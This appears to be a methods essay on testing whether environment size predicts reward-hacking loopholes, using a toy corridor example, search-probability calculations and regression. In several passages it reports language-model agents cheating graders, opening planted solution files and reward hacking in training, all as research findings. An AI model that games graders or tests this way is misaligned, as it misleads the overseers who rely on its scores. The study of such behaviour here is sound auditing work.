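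Very long tasks can have few successful exploits when their designers carefully separate the grader from the agent. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 engineering tasks on which models use hundreds of millions of tokens on average. The grader runs outside the agent's workspace and uses test cases that the agent cannot inspect. Before accepting a task, the researchers told agents to maximise their score without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. In 2,912 later runs, the researchers set the score to zero whenever a model had deliberately cheated and the exploit had reached the graded work, which changed only eight scores. Agents tried to cheat more often than that, but the other cheating runs had already scored zero. The 26 tasks are also the best of roughly 400 that had passed automated checks, so their low rate of successful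 cheating reflects careful selection and is weak evidence about long tasks in general.

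## How to test whether size predicts loopholes in a set of environments

Difficulty, prompts and the choice of agent all changed how often language models cheated, so a fair test of size has to hold them fixed. Some of the choices involved could also decide the result if someone made them after seeing the data. It is safest to work in this order:

1. Fix the unit and the threshold. Count one loophole for each necessary repair, and count a behaviour only if it costs a stated amount of true return.
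2. Record the nominal, reachable and effective size of every environment, along with its number of rules and special cases. If nobody can compute one of the sizes, mark it as missing.
3. Vary size and irregularity separately, so that some large environments have regular rules and some small ones have odd rules.
4. Search every environment with the same agents, prompts and budget.
5. Compare each size with the loopholes known to be present, and separately with the loopholes that the search found.

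The third step is easiest when the researcher builds the environments. *MDP Playground* (2019) presents software that can build environments and vary properties such as irrelevant features independently, although its purpose is to study how well agents learn.

### Eight versions of a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of six cells in a row. It starts in the second cell from the left and should leave its parcel at the door at the left end. It can move up, down, left or right, but moving up or down only bumps it into a wall. Reaching the door earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point and ends the run, which otherwise lasts five moves. The proxy and true rewards are identical, so this version has no loophole.

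A researcher can now make three changes, each of which can be on or off:

- Extra states: the wallpaper switches at random among 100 patterns after every move and affects nothing else.
- Extra actions: the robot gets twelve more buttons, none of which does anything.
- An odd rule: pushing up against the wall in the rightmost cell earns 2 proxy points and no true points.

All combinations make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, called a factorial design. In the version with only the odd rule, the robot chooses among four actions in each of five cells, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies. Of these, 256 deliver the parcel, 767 earn nothing, and one moves right four times and then pushes up. That policy earns 2 proxy points, twice as much as a delivery, so the odd rule is a loophole. The only repair needed is to delete the rule.

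The exploit takes all five moves, so only one sequence of actions produces it. The last column below gives the average number of loopholes that 1,000 runs of random play would find:

| Extra states | Extra actions | Odd rule | States | Actions | Loopholes present | Loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.62 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
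| No | Yes | Yes | 6 | 16 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Yes | No | No | 600 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600 | 4 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 600 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 600 | 16 | 1 | 0.001 |

The effect of a change is the average of the four versions with it minus the average of the four versions without it. For loopholes present, the odd rule has an effect of 1, and the extra states and actions have no effect. For loopholes found, the odd rule has an effect of +0.31 and the extra actions have an effect of −0.31. Someone who looked only at the search results would conclude that the extra actions make an environment safer by about as much as the odd rule makes it more dangerous.

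The buttons matter only when the environment contains the odd rule. A researcher who started from the clean corridor and changed one thing at a time would have missed this. Like the second set of experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, a factorial design separates the effects of individual changes, and it can also detect effects that depend on a combination of changes.

A different search would have found the loophole in all four versions that contain it. In this search, the auditor places the robot in a random unfinished state, tries one random action and compares the two rewards. One test in 20 triggers the odd rule if there are four actions, and one in 80 if there are sixteen. Even with sixteen actions, the chance that a thousand tests would all miss it is less than four in a million. The search needs a simulator that can start from any state and someone who can judge the true reward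 of each test, which is often harder to get.

Effective size is six in all eight versions, so it cannot explain the differences either. The design tests only whether states and actions create loopholes by themselves. It cannot show how often real designers write odd rules, because the researcher decided where to put those rules.

### How extra actions hide an exploit

If an exploit requires one exact sequence of k actions and the agent picks each action at random from n options, each attempt has a 1 in nᵏ chance of finding it. For five actions, this is 1 in 1,024 when n is 4 and 1 in 1,048,576 when n is 16. An auditor would need about 3,070 attempts in the first case and 3.1 million in the second to have a 95% chance of finding the exploit.

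The calculation changes if the extra buttons do something. If each of the four moves has four identical buttons, the chance of pressing a correct one is 4/16 at every step, and the odds return to 1 in 1,024. Copying only some of the moves can help or hinder the search:

| The twelve extra buttons | Chance of the exploit per attempt |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Three more copies of each move | 1 in 1,024 |
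| Twelve more copies of "right" | About 1 in 37 |
| Twelve more copies of "left" | 1 in 1,048,576 |

All four versions have sixteen actions and one loophole. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with this kind of uneven copying. The agents had to get from the bottom right corner of a four-room grid to the top left, and the action set contained many copies of "Right". As the number of copies grew, agents trained with a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions stayed near the start. Agents trained with the paper's own algorithm, which discounts redundant actions, reached the goal.

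Baram and colleagues treat two actions as redundant if they lead to the same next state. This definition is useful for exploring, but an auditor should not copy it exactly. In the last cell of the corridor, pushing up and pressing a useless button both leave the robot where it was, but only one of them is rewarded, so merging them would remove the loophole from the model.

These odds are also close to the worst case. In their study of learning difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when only one sequence of actions earns any reward, even the best algorithm may have to try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of success. Most environments are easier. For the first 50 decisions of Freeway, with three actions each, the worst case is over 10²⁵ steps of training, but PPO and DQN both solved it in fewer than 1.5 million. The odds of finding an exploit that gives small rewards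 along the way will be much better than one in nᵏ.

If a search finds no exploit, the auditor should report how much that rules out. When 1,000 independent runs find none, the chance of finding one in a single run is probably below about 3 in 1,000. In the corridor with useless buttons, that chance is well below 3 in 1,000, but the environment still contains a loophole.

This holds only if the runs are independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer file, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Ten games with a shared memory therefore count as one search.

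### Comparing existing environments

To learn whether designers in practice make more mistakes in larger environments, a researcher has to study environments that other people built for real use. The researcher cannot add or remove rules in these environments, but can count the rules and use a statistical model to separate their effect from that of size.

Loopholes are counts, so a natural choice is Poisson regression, which predicts the logarithm of the expected number. The first model uses only size:

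log(expected loopholes) = a + b log|S|.

The second also uses the number of rules, m:

log(expected loopholes) = a + b log|S| + c log m.

Fitting the models means choosing the values of a, b and c that make the observed counts most probable. If the slope b is 1, an environment with ten times as many states is expected to have ten times as many loopholes, as it would if designers entered every outcome separately. If b is 0, size makes no difference, as with a fixed set of shared rules. A slope of 0.1 would mean about 26% more loopholes for each tenfold increase in states. The same models can use |A|, reachable size or effective size in place of |S|.

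A model with an extra term always fits its training data at least as well as the same model without it, so the comparison has to use environments that were not used to fit either model. With 20 environments, the researcher can fit both models on 15, predict the other five, and rotate until every environment has been held out. Each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual count. For example, if a held-out environment has three loopholes, a size model that predicted an average of 1 gave that count a probability of about 6%, while a second model that predicted an average of 2.5 gave it about 21%. The model with the higher total score predicts better.

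The test needs two simpler models for comparison, one that predicts the average count for every environment and one that uses only the number of rules. If size predicts no better than the average, there is no predictive effect to explain. If rules alone predict as well as rules and size together, size adds nothing. When the number of rules grows with the number of states, as it often does, the data may not be enough to separate their effects. It helps to include environments that break this pattern, such as a large board game with few rules and a small puzzle with many exceptions.

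The researcher should keep environments that share code in the same set when splitting the data into training and test sets. Two versions of Pong with different time limits have many of the same faults, so a test on one is not fully independent if the model was trained on the other.

Laidlaw and colleagues similarly compared size with a structural measure, but to predict whether PPO would solve each of their 155 environments within five million steps. Such a comparison needs a baseline. PPO solved 95 of the environments, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time. Their size-based estimate, with the best possible cut-off, was right 67% of the time, and their measure of how far ahead an agent must search was right 86% of the time.

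### What twenty environments can show

A simpler test is to rank the environments by size and by number of loopholes, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. With 20 environments, the correlation has to be at least about 0.45, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that strong only one time in twenty. If many environments tie because they have no loopholes or only one, it is better to shuffle the loophole counts among the environments thousands of times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

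If the true correlation between size and loopholes were 0.45, about half of all studies with 20 environments would fail to find a significant correlation. The true correlation would have to be about 0.6 for such a study to have an 80% chance of finding one. If the true correlation were 0.3, an 80% chance would require about 90 environments.

A null result from a sample this small is therefore weak evidence. If 20 environments show a correlation of exactly zero, the true correlation could still plausibly lie anywhere between −0.45 and 0.45. Size is then not a strong predictor in this set, but a modest link remains possible.

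Noise in the loophole counts adds to the problem. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the point in training at which at least half of a language model's attempts at coding tasks become reward hacks. Repeated runs with the same settings reached this point at different times. Two rankings of eight training recipes by this measure, each based on a different set of five runs per recipe, had an average correlation of only 0.67.

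Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, ranked the eight recipes with a correlation of 0.85. With only eight recipes, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.97. Narrowing a range like this requires more environments, because repeating runs only makes each count more reliable.

### How a test can mislead

More teams study well-known environments, and many of these are large. Suppose every environment has two loopholes, and each team that studies one has a 10% chance of finding each loophole. An environment that 30 teams have studied will have about 1.9 known loopholes on average, and one that two teams have studied will have about 0.4. If the popular environments are the large ones, large environments will seem to have five times as many loopholes. Using the same search budget for every environment prevents this. For published results, the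 researcher can add the number of searches to the model, although few people report searches that found nothing.

Lists of exploits also leave out the environments where nobody found any, so they can't show whether small or large environments are riskier. Suppose a list has 30 cases from small environments and 30 from large ones. If people had built 3,000 small environments and 300 large ones, 1% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones would be on the list. If they had built 300 small and 3,000 large, the percentages would be reversed, but the list would be the same. The collection of around 60 cases that Krakovna's team described is therefore useful for studying how exploits work, but not for calculating how often they occur. We can calculate a rate from the search of 1,860 terminal tasks by Bercovich's team, because it also counts the tasks where they found no exploit.

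Counting the loopholes in each environment does not remove reporting bias if the list includes only environments with at least one loophole. Suppose small environments have 0.1 loopholes on average and large ones have 1. Among those with at least one loophole, the averages are about 1.05 and 1.58, so a tenfold difference looks much smaller. Reporting bias can therefore hide a real effect of size as well as create a false one.

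Larger environments are often harder, and their graders may also work differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* strings tasks together in chains of up to seven steps. Exploit rates are low for the shortest chains, rise moderately up to four steps, jump at five and then level off. In all four families of tasks, the fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so agents can no longer confirm their own work. Because length and the type of check change together, the jump doesn't show that longer tasks cause cheating. To separate the two, a researcher could put a hidden check early in some short chains and leave it out of some long ones.

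The choice of agent can affect exploit rates more than any environment property being tested. Across thirteen models, exploit rates on the same benchmark tasks ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, eleven single-player games each contained a planted solution file. Three of the twelve models never opened one, and another did so in 56.3% of its runs. An auditor who used only one of those three models would have missed this loophole in all eleven games. If a team tests its small environments with an old model and its large ones with a new model, the result will mostly reflect the difference between the models.

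Using several agents in every environment is the best protection. It also helps to include some settings where the exploit takes little skill, so that both weak and strong models can use it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* takes this approach, though it may miss more complicated hacks by the best models. If agents learn during the test, the training settings also have to stay fixed, because Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or task order could considerably change when hacking began, even with the same starting model.

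A study can't test whether size predicts loopholes if all its environments are the same size. The correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by the spread in size, which is zero. Atari games in a shared format have this problem if the study uses nominal size. Slight differences in size are nearly as uninformative, because noise in the loophole counts will hide any effect they have.

### When size is good enough

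Size can stand in for a loophole count if it passes three checks in a sample of the environments that someone has searched properly. The sampled environments should share an encoding and range in size by at least a factor of ten. Size should predict the number of loopholes in held-out environments better than the average count does. The relationship should also hold under a second kind of search, such as reading the code, because a relationship that appears only in random play may reflect how easy the loopholes are to find rather than how many there are.

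Even if size predicts loopholes, it is worth using only if nothing equally easy to measure predicts them better. Suppose an auditor has 100 environments and time to inspect 20. Choosing at random would cover about 20% of the loopholes. If the largest fifth of the test sample contained 40% of its loopholes, inspecting the 20 largest environments should roughly double the yield. If the fifth with the most rules contained 60%, the auditor should rank by number of rules instead.

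If no sample of the environments has been searched for loopholes, the auditor should choose a measure of size based on how the designer built them. If someone wrote each outcome separately, the number of entries is a reasonable first guess at where the mistakes are. If shared rules generate the outcomes, the auditor should count the rules and special cases and ignore the number of states. In both cases, the ranking is only useful for deciding what to inspect first. It can't show that a small environment is safe, and the auditor needs to check it again whenever the encoding, the tools or the grader changes.
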